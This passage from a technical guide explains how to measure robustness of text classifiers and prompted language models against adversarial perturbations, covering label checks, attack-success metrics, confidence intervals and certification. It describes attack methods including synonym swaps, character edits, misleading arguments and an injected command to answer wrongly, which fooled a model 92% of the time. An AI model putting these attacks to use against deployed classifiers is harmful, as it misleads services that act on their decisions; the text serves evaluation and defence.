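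AdvGLUE's filtering gives a rough idea of how many AdvGLUE++ examples might have the wrong label. AdvGLUE's annotators rejected about two thirds of the word-level QQP examples they saw. For nearly a third of all these examples, at least four of the five annotators agreed that the other label was right. The examples had passed the transfer step, which favours edits that change the correct answer, so the rate in AdvGLUE++ could be lower. But AdvGLUE++ may include texts with more than 15% of their words changed, which could raise the rate.

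Dyrmishi and colleagues' study of film reviews supports the same conclusion. For five of the nine word-replacement attacks they tested, people gave more than a quarter of the altered reviews the wrong label.

Testers still use AdvGLUE++ without correcting for labels that the attacks made wrong. The aiXamine tests include it, and according to QCRI's documentation page *QQP*, the scoring program compares each answer with the label the question pair had before the attack. A 20-point gap between two models on this test probably reflects a real difference, but a score of 75% doesn't mean that the model misread a quarter of the texts.

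### Fixed set or adaptive attack

The main advantage of a fixed set is that every model gets the same items. If one model scores higher than another, it can't be because an attack searched longer or found easier edits for one of them. Other researchers can also repeat the test years later.

Fixed sets are also cheap to run. In 2023, one pass through AdvGLUE's 738 public items cost $2.66 with GPT-4, and all of AdvGLUE++ cost about $146. An adaptive attack can take hundreds of queries per text, and the tester has to repeat it for every model.

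Checking the labels once, instead of after every attack, also saves money. At AdvGLUE's pay rates, five judgements cost about 40 cents for an SST-2 sentence and a dollar for an MNLI pair, so checking 1,000 new MNLI examples after each adaptive attack would cost about $1,000 per model. Wang and colleagues built AdvGLUE partly because people were running attack software without such checks. They cite an earlier finding that as few as 65.5% of the altered texts from one attack were valid.

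But a fixed test set becomes less useful over time. AdvGLUE's examples exploit mistakes that BERT and RoBERTa had in common, and newer models may have different weaknesses. The leaderboard on the AdvGLUE website has no entries after July 2022.

The test items are also public. The researchers originally kept them hidden and scored models themselves, but released them with detailed annotations in January 2024. Any model trained since then may have had the answers in its training data. Earlier models could have learned the original GLUE items and their labels, which would help whenever an edit left the text recognisable.

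New items can reduce this risk. For their NLI tests, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis generated new hypotheses using two models that they weren't evaluating. Volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only those on which every label matched. This left 168 pairs in the style of MNLI and 148 written to avoid telltale words. Both sets are small, but no model released before them could have memorised them.

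The most serious limitation is that a fixed set doesn't adapt to the model being tested. BERT did well on reviews that had fooled a recurrent network, but failed on most reviews when Jin and colleagues attacked it directly. A developer who saw only the first result would think BERT was very robust. Failing a correctly labelled item does show a real weakness, but a model that passes may still fail on a different edit of the same text.

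A fixed set is therefore better for comparing many models or checking whether an update has made a model worse. Claiming that a model is robust in the worst case requires an adaptive attack, with people checking the labels of the examples that fool the model.

Testers can combine a fixed test set with an adaptive attack without spending much. AdvGLUE's released annotations let them score the human-checked items separately from the rest. For AdvGLUE++, testers should have people relabel a sample from each task, starting with QQP and RTE, before trusting the scores. They can then run an adaptive attack on a few hundred new texts to look for weaknesses that the fixed items missed.

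## Scoring the test

A robustness test records the model's answer to each text before and after the perturbation. Most published measures use the same counts but divide them differently, so a score of 25% may describe different results in different papers.

In a hypothetical test on 200 film reviews, the model classifies 180 correctly before any edits. The tester runs a word-replacement attack on those 180, and 45 of the model's new answers are wrong when scored against the original labels. The attack skips the other 20 reviews, which still count as errors. Annotators read the 45 edited reviews and find that 18 of the edits reversed the reviewer's opinion, so the model's new labels for those 18 were correct.

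### Accuracy and attack success

- $N$ is the number of texts.
- $c_i$ is 1 if the model is right about text $i$ before the edit, and 0 if it's wrong.
- $r_i$ is the same for the edited text, scored against the original label. It is 0 for the 20 texts that the attack skips.
- $v_i$ is 1 if the original label still holds after the edit, and 0 if it doesn't.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | Example |
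|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, $A$ | $\sum c_i / N$ | How often is the model right on ordinary text? | 180/200 = 90% |
| Robust accuracy, $R$ | $\sum r_i / N$ | How often is it still right under this attack? | 135/200 = 67.5% |
| Accuracy drop | $A - R$ | How many points does the attack cost? | 22.5 points |
| PDR | $(A - R)/A$ | What share of its clean accuracy does the model lose? | 22.5/90 = 25% |
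| ASR | $\sum c_i(1-r_i) / \sum c_i$ | How often does the attack turn a right answer wrong? | 45/180 = 25% |
| Valid ASR | $\sum c_i(1-r_i)v_i / \sum c_i$ | How often does it do so without changing the right answer? | 27/180 = 15% |

Robust accuracy includes the mistakes a model makes without any attack, but ASR doesn't, so a worse model can have a lower, and so better, ASR. If a second model got 100 of the 200 reviews right and the attack made 20 of those answers wrong, its ASR would be 20%, but its robust accuracy would be 40%.

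ASR and PDR are equal here because the attack edited only texts that the model had classified correctly. The same relation holds in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023), where TextFooler cut one model's accuracy from 90.6% to 5.9%. Dividing the 84.7-point drop by 90.6 gives the paper's ASR of 93.49%.

*Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) measures the accuracy drop between GLUE and AdvGLUE++ with a formula that pairs each clean text with one edited version. AdvGLUE++ has several versions of many texts, so a tester should first average the results for each original text. Otherwise, the texts with the most versions count the most, and those are probably the easiest to attack.

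Zhu and colleagues introduced the performance drop rate (PDR), the fraction of the original performance lost under attack, because their models and datasets started from very different levels of performance. PDR can't exceed 1, but it has no lower limit, so averages can mislead. When they gave Vicuna instructions that BERT-Attack had altered to attack Flan-T5-large, the average PDR was −1.39, with a standard deviation of 5.67. Taken literally, this means the altered instructions more than doubled Vicuna's performance. A rise from 5% to 15% accuracy gives a PDR of −2, which is enough to cancel out, in an average, two datasets on which accuracy fell to zero.

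Counting the 18 invalid edits as failed attacks gives a valid ASR of 15% and raises robust accuracy to 153/200, or 76.5%. However, the attack stopped on those 18 reviews as soon as the model's label changed, and it might have found valid edits if it had rejected the invalid ones and kept searching. Excluding the 18 reviews would give a valid ASR of 27/162, or 16.7%. If annotators check only a random sample of the successes, the tester can estimate the valid ASR by multiplying the ASR by the share of the sample that is valid.

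### Answers that change in both directions

Suppose the tester adds random typos to all 200 reviews instead of running an attack. The typos turn 30 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right. Accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, a drop of only 10 points, although correctness has changed on 40 reviews. The flip rate counts all of these changes:

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}(x_i) \neq \hat{y}(x_i')\right]$$

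- $x_i$ is the original text and $x_i'$ the edited one.
- $\hat{y}$ is the model's label.
- $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match.

With two labels, every flip changes whether the answer is correct, so the flip rate is 40/200, or 20%. With three labels, as in full NLI, a model can also replace one wrong answer with another, which raises the flip rate but leaves accuracy unchanged.

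ASR and PDR now differ. The typos broke 30 of 180 right answers, so the ASR is 16.7%, but the PDR is only 10/90, or 11.1%, because the typos also turned some wrong answers into right ones. PDR also includes the accuracy the model could get by guessing. If guessing gets half of these reviews right, the model's accuracy fell from 40 points above chance to 30, a loss of 25%.

*Are You Sure?* (2023), a study of how language models respond when a user challenges their answers, reports separate flip rates for initially right and initially wrong answers. In this example, the rates would be 16.7% and 50%. They show that most of the stability came from reviews the model initially classified correctly.

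Like CheckList's invariance tests, the flip rate can be calculated without correct labels, but a low rate means little unless the model is also accurate. *ACTS* (2026), a benchmark for identifying ciphers from encrypted files, includes a simple rule that uses only file size. Adding 16 zero bytes to the start of a file never changed the rule's prediction, but it changed the prediction of a far more accurate machine-learning classifier 76.1% of the time.

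High accuracy also limits the flip rate. If an edit preserves the right label, two different answers can't both be correct, so the flip rate can't exceed the sum of the two error rates. Here, the limit is 10% plus 20%, or 30%. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), which studies the effect of reordering multiple-choice options, notes that this limit alone can make accurate models look more stable.

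The same paper also tested commercial models by asking the same question twice without reordering the options. Their answers changed about as often as after reordering, and only gpt-6-luna showed a clear additional effect from reordering. A tester should therefore measure the flip rate between two runs on unedited text as a baseline. If that rate were 15% in the typo example, most of the 20% flip rate might be unrelated to typos.

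### Several versions of each text

When each text has several edited versions, "worst case" can mean two things. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the model is right about version $j$ of text $i$, and 0 if it's wrong:

$$W_{\text{text}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_j Y_{ij} \qquad\qquad W_{\text{version}} = \min_j \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_{ij}$$

$W_{\text{text}}$ is the share of texts that the model gets right in every version. $W_{\text{version}}$ is its accuracy under the most damaging kind of edit, which is how Romanou and colleagues calculate the worst drop in each group of perturbations. Suppose there are ten kinds of edit, each text fails under exactly one, and the failures are evenly spread. Accuracy is 90% under every kind of edit, so $W_{\text{version}}$ is 90%, but $W_{\text{text}}$ is zero.

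Adding versions of a review can lower either score but never raise it. If each version had an independent 5% chance of failure, the model would get 95% of reviews right when tested on one version of each, but only 60% right on all ten versions.

Worst-case accuracy can be a good summary of a model's accuracy and how much its answers vary. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) compared ways to use a few orderings of multiple-choice options to estimate how much answers vary across all orderings. For two of its subsets of orderings, worst-case accuracy was the measure most closely related to the combination of that variation and the original accuracy.

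### Item difficulty and sensitivity to wording

A model can be wrong half the time because half the texts are too hard for it, or because it misclassifies half the versions of every text. Romanou and colleagues separate these two sources of error by splitting the variance of $Y$.

Let $p_i$ be the share of versions of text $i$ that the model gets right, and let $\bar{p}$ be the average of these shares. Variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. Since $Y$ is always 0 or 1, squaring it changes nothing, so the total variance is $\bar{p} - \bar{p}^2$. Subtracting and adding the average of $p_i^2$ splits it in two:

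$$\underbrace{\bar{p} - \bar{p}^2}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^2 - \bar{p}^2\right)}_{\text{item difficulty}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{sensitivity to wording}}$$

The item-difficulty term is the variance of $p_i$ across texts, which is large if some texts are consistently easy and others consistently hard. The wording term is the average variance within a text, which is zero if rewording a text never changes whether the model classifies it correctly.

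Here is the calculation for four reviews:

| Review | Share of versions right, $p_i$ | $p_i^2$ | $p_i(1-p_i)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The total variance is 0.7 − 0.49 = 0.21. Item difficulty accounts for 0.60 − 0.49 = 0.11, and wording for the other 0.10. Romanou and colleagues call the share due to wording the brittleness score, which here is 0.10/0.21, or 48%. For a model tested on several benchmarks, they add up the variances before dividing. If they averaged the ratios instead, a benchmark with very little variance could dominate the score.

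The brittleness score is a share of the variance, so it doesn't measure how often the model fails. A model that is always right on 96 reviews out of 100 and right half the time on the other four has an accuracy of 98%, but its brittleness score is 51%, slightly higher than that of the model in the table. A tester should also report the wording variance, which is 0.01 for this model and 0.10 for the one in the table.

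Random variation between runs can also look like sensitivity to wording. If a model has an even chance of classifying a review correctly whatever the wording, the formula attributes a variance of about 0.25 to wording. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they treat their wording variance as an upper bound on the effect of the perturbations. A tester who runs each version several times could estimate the variation between runs and subtract it.

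### Words changed and queries used

Two attacks with the same ASR aren't equally worrying if one changes 5% of the words and the other 20%. For word replacements, the share of words changed is:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[w_k \neq w_k']$$

Here, $n$ is the number of words, and $w_k$ and $w_k'$ are the words in position $k$ before and after the edit. This formula doesn't work for inserted or deleted words. Adding "Well" to the start of a sentence shifts every later word by one position, so nearly all of them would count as changed. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) instead uses edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Adding "Well" gives an edit distance of 1.

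The average number of queries measures how much effort an attack needed. It is the total number of texts sent to the model divided by the number of texts attacked. In the masked-inference paper, TextFooler used an average of 440 queries against an ordinary fine-tuned model and 1,291 against a version trained with adversarial data augmentation. Robust accuracy was 5.9% for the ordinary model and 32.0% for the augmented one. Testers should state whether the average includes failed searches, because leaving them out excludes the texts that were hardest to attack.

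### Confidence intervals

A different set of 200 reviews would give a slightly different score. The usual 95% confidence interval for a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ items is:

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

This formula relies on a normal approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that such intervals work well with thousands of items but are usually too narrow with fewer than a few hundred. The clearest failure is a perfect score on a small set, for which the formula gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval avoids that:

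$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

| Result | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, 135 of 200 | 61.0% to 74.0% | 60.7% to 73.6% |
| The same accuracy on a small set, 27 of 40 | 53.0% to 82.0% | 52.0% to 79.9% |
| A perfect score, 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% |
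| ASR, 45 of 180 | 18.7% to 31.3% | 19.2% to 31.8% |
| Valid ASR, 27 of 180 | 9.8% to 20.2% | 10.5% to 20.9% |

A model with a robust accuracy of 67.5% on 40 reviews could be barely better than guessing. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) released evalstats, a software tool that gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo also cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

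When two scores come from the same texts, they should be compared text by text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating the difference for each question and then the uncertainty of the average difference. In the typo example, the difference is 1 for the 30 broken answers, −1 for the 10 repaired ones and 0 for the rest. The approximate interval for the 10-point drop is 4.0 to 16.0 points. Treating the clean and edited results as separate samples would widen it to 3.1 to 16.9. The same method works for two models tested on the same edited texts.

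There is little point in testing whether the drop in accuracy from a search attack differs from zero. The attack edits only texts that the model classified correctly, so accuracy can't rise, and a single success lowers it.

Treating several versions of one review as independent can understate the standard error of the score. Suppose a tester makes ten versions of each of 200 reviews, and the model labels 80% of the 2,000 versions correctly. The standard error is 0.9 percentage points if the answers are independent. But if the model always gives all ten versions of a review the same label, the test has only 200 independent results, and the standard error is 2.8 points.

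*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calculates a confidence interval by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. For the reviews, a tester would draw 200 at random, allowing repeats, keep all ten versions of each, and recalculate the score. The tester would repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. This is a form of bootstrap, which Arawjo warns against for fewer than 100 items.

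When many models are compared, some gaps will look significant by chance. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a ranking of nine models on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. After a correction for comparing all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models weren't statistically significant.

### Why a failed attack gives only an upper bound

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of texts it classifies correctly under every edit the tester allows. An attack tries only some of those edits, so it can miss errors. In the running example, the 20 ordinary errors and 27 valid successes mean that true robust accuracy on these reviews is at most 76.5%. It could be much lower. The confidence interval doesn't account for missed errors, because it covers only the uncertainty from the sampling of reviews.

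Random testing is even weaker evidence about the worst case. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

An attack can also fail because the model doesn't output the information the attack relies on. For example, a defence that outputs only the winner of a majority vote gives TextFooler no confidence scores. The masked-inference paper replaced its defence's vote with an average of the model's scores during testing, because the vote could have given a false impression of robustness.

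*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a way to check an attack. The tester modifies the defended model so that adversarial examples are certain to exist, then runs the same attack on it. If the attack doesn't find them, its failure against the original model isn't good evidence of robustness.

### How certification gives a lower bound

Certification replaces the search with a proof that no allowed edit can change the model's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of texts for which the model is right and the proof succeeds. A model may be robust on a text even if the proof fails, so:

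$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\leq\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\leq\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) brought the two bounds close together. The paper allowed similar-word replacements at every position, which gave the median IMDB review about $10^{31}$ versions. Its method calculates lower and upper limits on each number inside the network across all those versions, one layer at a time. If the right label still has the highest score in the worst case, the text is certified. For one model, certified accuracy was 74.2% and accuracy under attack was 75.0%, so the true accuracy under the worst possible replacements was between them.

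They had to train that model specially to keep the ranges narrow. The ranges also grow with each layer, and *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) could not get a usable result from this method for BERT.

Randomized smoothing is more practical for large models because it needs only their answers. As *Text-CRS* (2023) explains, it takes any classifier, builds a new one from its answers to noisy copies of the input, and derives a guarantee for the new classifier. In the simplest version for text, the noise consists of hidden words:

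1. Keep $s$ of the text's $n$ words at random and replace the others with a mask symbol.
2. Have the model classify the masked text.
3. Repeat this many times and choose the label with the most votes.

Suppose an attacker replaces $d$ words. Whenever all $d$ are hidden, the model receives exactly the same masked text as before, so its vote doesn't change. The attack can therefore change a label's expected share of the votes by at most the probability that at least one replaced word is visible:

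$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s} \bigg/ \binom{n}{s}$$

The symbol $\binom{n}{s}$ is the number of ways to choose $s$ words from $n$. With two labels, no such attack can change the result if $p - \Delta > 0.5$, where $p$ is the winning label's share of the votes.

Suppose a review has 20 words, the tester keeps four each time, and 950 of 1,000 votes are for the right label. The votes are a sample, so the tester uses a cautious lower limit for $p$. The Clopper–Pearson method, which calculates an exact interval for a proportion, gives a limit of about 93.5%.

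| Words replaced | Largest shift, $\Delta$ | Votes left for the right label | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 73.5% | yes |
| 2 | 36.8% | 56.7% | yes |
| 3 | 50.9% | 42.6% | no |

The certified radius is therefore two words. The drawback is that the model has to recognise the sentiment from only four of the 20 words. If the tester kept ten, replacing a single word could shift half the votes, so even a unanimous vote wouldn't give a certificate. *CERT-ED* (2024) reports a case in which 95% masking reduced accuracy on IMDB reviews to 50%, no better than guessing.

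*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) fills the gaps with similar words and discards copies whose meaning has drifted, to reduce this drawback. It also multiplies $\Delta$ by a factor between 0 and 1 that represents how stable the filled-in meaning is. A smaller factor gives a larger certified radius, but the guarantee then depends on that factor being right. If each filler is a synonym of the word it replaces, an attacker who changes that word can also change the filler, so the simple argument about identical masked texts no longer applies.

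Masking also certifies only against word replacements. Huang and colleagues instead delete words at random, which lets them certify against insertions and deletions as well. Their guarantee holds with a chosen high probability because it relies on sampled votes. It applies only to the voting classifier, so a company that deploys the original model is not covered. The voting classifier also takes many queries to run, 200,000 for 200 reviews at 1,000 votes each.

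A certificate can cover edits that should change the answer. Replacing "good" with "bad" is a one-word change, so a review with a certified radius of two words keeps its label after that edit. *SAFER* (2020) avoids much of this problem by certifying only against replacements from a list of synonyms, but the list has to be accurate. The causal-intervention paper also found that SAFER gained some robustness but its clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82%.

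### The minimum a report must state

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* asks researchers to specify the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, because a claim of robustness can't be tested without them. For a classification test, a report should state at least:

- the model version, the prompt, and how the tester read the label and counted unreadable replies
- the allowed edits, the attack's access to the model and its query limit
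- the number of texts, with clean and robust accuracy on the same texts
- the counts behind any ASR, including how many successes passed a label check and who checked them
- the average share of words changed and number of queries, and whether these include failed searches
- the number of versions of each text, and whether the score is an average or a worst case
- a confidence interval that treats all versions of one text as a group

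For the running example, the main result would read: "On 200 reviews, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 67.5% under the attack (95% interval 60.7% to 73.6%). The attack changed 45 of the 180 correct answers, and annotators confirmed the original label for 27 of those, giving a valid ASR of 15.0% (10.5% to 20.9%)."

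## Running the test on current models and reading the result

A fine-tuned classifier always returns one of its labels, but a prompted model may refuse, write a response with no label in it, or answer the same text differently on two runs. The tester has to decide how to handle these cases before seeing any results on perturbed inputs, because each decision can change the score by several points.

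### The procedure for a prompted model

1. Write the prompt, naming the allowed labels, and don't change it afterwards.
2. Write the parser, the program that finds the label in a reply. Read about 50 clean replies by hand to check that it doesn't miss any labels.
3. Decide how to count refusals and malformed answers, such as a reply that names both labels.
4. Set the temperature, the length limit for replies and the reasoning effort.
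5. Note the exact version of the model and the date.
6. Run the clean texts twice, changing nothing.
7. Run the perturbed texts with the same settings.

The prompt has to stay fixed because an edit that fools a model under one prompt may fail under another. In *DecisionRobust*, edits made while Jev was picking from a list of options fooled it 28.7% of the time. The same edits fooled it only 20.3% of the time when it had to give the probability that a statement was true.

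Refusals and malformed answers need separate counts, and connection errors need their own rule. Deniz and colleagues retried failed requests up to five times, which is reasonable for a network fault, but retrying an unreadable reply would give the model extra chances to get the answer right.

Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. Deniz and colleagues set it to 0, so that the model always picks the most probable word, and ran each prompt once. They also limited replies to 2,048 tokens. A model that writes out its reasoning may reach such a limit before it gives a label.

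Reasoning effort, which sets how much a model reasons before it answers, can also change the result. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) misspelled 10% of the words in questions from four benchmarks by replacing one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with reasoning off, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with reasoning effort set to high. GPT-4o, a much older model, lost 8.0 points. They tested GPT-5.4 on only 100 questions from each benchmark, so the gap between its two settings could partly be chance, but the results give no sign that reasoning protects a model against typos.

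Providers can update hosted models without notice, so Deniz and colleagues recorded each one's identifier and last test date. Sending the clean and perturbed texts in mixed order also helps, because an update during the test then affects both.

In an invented example, a company tests a model on 500 customer messages, each labelled as a complaint or not.

| Run | Right label | Wrong label | Refused | Unreadable | Accuracy |
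|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, first run | 460 | 36 | 1 | 3 | 92.0% |
| Clean, second run | 458 | 38 | 1 | 3 | 91.6% |
| With typos | 420 | 55 | 5 | 20 | 84.0% |

Typos lowered accuracy by 8 points. Among replies that contained a label, accuracy fell by only 4.3 points, from 92.7% to 88.4%. Nearly half of the loss therefore came from replies without a usable label, and a better prompt or parser might fix some of those.

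The second clean run gives the noise floor, which is how often right answers become wrong when the input hasn't changed. Suppose 10 of the 460 right answers became wrong when the tester asked again, and 52 became wrong when the tester added typos. The rates are 2.2% and 11.3%, so typos probably account for about nine of the eleven percentage points.

### The noise floor in JevAdvBench

*JevAdvBench* has one of the clearest measurements of a noise floor. The researchers sent each clean question to Jev twice before attacking it, and excluded the question from the attack results if either answer was wrong. They then sent each remaining clean question three more times. Only 4 of those 2,388 answers were wrong, a noise floor of 0.17%. The attacks turned 46.3% of Jev's correct answers wrong, so noise explains almost none of their success.

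Other testers should expect more noise than this, because the researchers measured it on questions that Jev had already answered correctly twice. The benchmark also favours questions on which Jev is stable, since 586 of its 862 reference labels are Jev's own answers, chosen because they stayed the same over ten runs. Three language models labelled the questions independently and almost always agreed with these answers, so most of the labels are probably right.

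The noise floor also depends on the task. *DecisionRobust* sent each clean item to the same version of Jev eight more times. None of the 98 SST-2 items received a wrong answer, but 3 of the 30 items about security incidents did.

Noise matters more when an attack makes many queries. *JevAdvBench*'s character attack needed a median of 578 queries per success. If each query had an independent 0.17% chance of a wrong answer, 578 harmless edits would produce at least one apparent success about 62% of the time. To avoid this problem, *JevAdvBench* sent the edited text three more times after the search and counted a success only if at least two of the three answers were wrong, which would almost never happen by chance at that noise level.

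### Why classic edits barely moved Jev

Jev is a "typed decision model" from the company TypeSafe. It takes content and a question with a fixed set of answers, and returns a decision instead of text. The decision can be the probability that a statement is true, a choice from a list, or a level on a scale. TypeSafe trained it to give calibrated probabilities, meaning that answers given an 80% probability should be right about 80% of the time. Its decisions always have a valid format, so the tester doesn't need a parser.

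The table shows how often each of eight of the twelve attacks in *JevAdvBench* changed a correct decision to a wrong one, counting only edits that passed a label check.

| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Reordering the answer options | 2.4% |
| Paraphrasing one passage | 8.0% |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 9.1% |
| Editing characters | 24.1% |
| Adding someone's opinion about the answer | 57.5% |
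| Adding irrelevant background | 67.4% |
| Adding a flawed argument for a wrong answer | 77.2% |
| Adding a command to give a wrong answer | 92.0% |

In one item, a customer asks how many disposable virtual cards they can make per day, and Jev has to choose what a direct answer must contain. The right option is "limit", and Jev chose it with a confidence of 1.00 after a character edit, a synonym swap, a paraphrase and a reordering of the options. The researchers then added an argument that the number of cards depends on the customer's balance, so the direct answer must be the account balance. Jev chose "balance" with a confidence of about 0.96.

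A likely reason for the difference is that classic edits express the same evidence in other words, while an argument gives the model something new to consider. *JevAdvBench* doesn't test this explanation directly. Some of the difference also comes from the label check, which lowered the success rate of character edits from 41.2% to 24.1% and of synonyms from 27.5% to 9.1%.

An attack's success rate also depends on how much it searches. Attacks that reword the text succeeded 0.8% of the time when they used only the first edit that a language model proposed. Across all the attacks, the success rate was 13.1% with a single proposal and 43.2% with a full search.

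*DecisionRobust* shows that a longer search can make classic edits effective. Charmer, the character attack that still beat Jev on most SST-2 items after label checks, averaged 5,756 queries across four datasets, while *JevAdvBench* stopped its character attack after 1,024. TextFooler, which succeeded far less often, averaged 329. The two benchmarks use different questions, so query count may not be the only reason Charmer did better. But the claim that classic edits barely affect Jev holds only for short searches.

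The overall success rate of 46.3% also depends on language-model judges. When another model labelled 52 of the edited texts, it agreed with the first round of label checks on only 75% of them, and later checks were stricter. If we count every edit that the checks removed as a failed attack, the success rate falls to 32.3%, which is still far above the noise floor.

Jev's confidence doesn't reliably reveal an attack. Many services act on an answer automatically if its confidence is above a threshold such as 0.8. On questions that Jev had answered correctly and confidently, 58.7% of its answers stayed above that threshold under attack, and 23.5% of those were wrong.

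Adding a misleading argument to the input is a fair test for a service that reads messages from strangers. It is of little use for measuring how a model handles careless typing, because nobody inserts a misleading argument by accident.

### aiXamine's scores, task by task

The aiXamine tests cover many more chat models, using the fixed sets AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++. Each cell shows the percentage accuracy on AdvGLUE, then on AdvGLUE++.

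| Model | MNLI | QNLI | QQP | RTE | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87 / 70 | 82 / 75 | 83 / 61 | 90 / 53 | 85 / 86 | 85 / 69 |
| Gemma4-31B | 79 / 56 | 86 / 79 | 85 / 61 | 88 / 58 | 79 / 83 | 83 / 67 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65 / 32 | 80 / 77 | 81 / 55 | 96 / 55 | 79 / 83 | 80 / 60 |
| GPT-5 mini | 74 / 47 | 80 / 83 | 79 / 55 | 90 / 53 | 72 / 82 | 79 / 64 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 67 / 57 | 87 / 80 | 83 / 56 | 84 / 44 | 68 / 72 | 78 / 62 |
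| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54 / 28 | 82 / 60 | 68 / 48 | 89 / 46 | 68 / 74 | 72 / 51 |
| GPT-4o | 50 / 36 | 77 / 61 | 72 / 49 | 90 / 47 | 66 / 78 | 71 / 54 |

The AdvGLUE scores come from only 576 items. The scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers on the public development sets, which have 121 items for MNLI, 148 for QNLI, 78 for QQP, 81 for RTE and 148 for SST-2. For example, Gemini's 83.33% on QQP is 65 correct answers out of 78.

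Scores on individual tasks are imprecise. GPT-5 mini's 79% on QQP has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points either way, compared with about 3 points for its AdvGLUE average. The six-point gap between the averages of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini is probably real, but the one-point gap between GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast is too small to show which is better.

AdvGLUE++ is much larger, with 38,054 items in this test, so its scores have less random error. Its main problem is that nobody checked the labels. Even models that got about 90% on the RTE items in AdvGLUE score close to 50% on those in AdvGLUE++, which is what they would get by guessing. This fits the earlier evidence that many labels are wrong.

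The MNLI scores on AdvGLUE++ are also strange. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 28%, below the 33% expected from guessing, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B got 60%. GPT-4o got 36%, but in 2023 the earlier GPT-4 scored between 47% and 71% on one half of these items, depending on which model the attack had targeted. A difference in the prompt or in how the program read the labels seems more likely than GPT-4o being so much less robust.

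### AdvGLUE is not a clean baseline

Deniz and colleagues mistakenly describe AdvGLUE as the "clean" condition and AdvGLUE++ as the perturbed one, and conclude that larger models lose much of their advantage on perturbed text. Both sets consist of adversarial items. On SST-2, which tests sentiment classification of film reviews, GPT-5 mini scores ten points higher on AdvGLUE++ than on AdvGLUE. If AdvGLUE were clean, this would mean that the attack had improved the model's accuracy.

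The gap between the two averages therefore doesn't measure the effect of perturbations, because the original texts, the models attacked and the quality of the labels also differ. The paper has no scores for the same models on ordinary GLUE items, so readers can't calculate an accuracy drop, a PDR or an attack success rate. A model that scores 79% on AdvGLUE might score 95% on clean text, which would mean the edits affect it badly, or 82%, which would mean they hardly affect it.

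Asante and colleagues make the missing comparison for older models, testing Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 on the SST-2, QQP and MNLI tasks from both GLUE and AdvGLUE++. They report that compressing a model generally made it more robust, meaning its accuracy dropped less. But the drop can also shrink because clean accuracy has fallen, so the two accuracies should be reported together.

### Model size

Deniz and colleagues found that overall scores on their safety, security and privacy tests rose quickly up to about four billion parameters and then levelled off. The table shows only the scores for perturbed classification, averaged over AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++.

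| Family | 0.8–1 billion parameters | 3–4 billion | 8–12 billion | 27–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 52.2 | 65.1 | 66.1 | 69.8 |
| Gemma 3 | 54.2 | 62.1 | 68.6 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3 | 36.2 | 43.9 | 56.9 | 67.6 |

Qwen fits the pattern well, but Llama gained almost 24 points beyond three billion parameters. The Llama models come from three releases, so size isn't the only difference between them.

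These scores can't show whether larger models resist edits better or are just better at the tasks. Yang and colleagues separated the two in 2024 by measuring clean accuracy and running a new attack against each model. On a news-sorting task, the attack success rate against T5 models fell steadily from 58% to 15% as model size increased. On SST-2, a medium-sized T5 was the easiest to fool, and the largest, despite having the best clean accuracy, was slightly easier to fool than the smallest. Larger models may therefore resist attacks better on some tasks but not others.

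### The collapse after distillation

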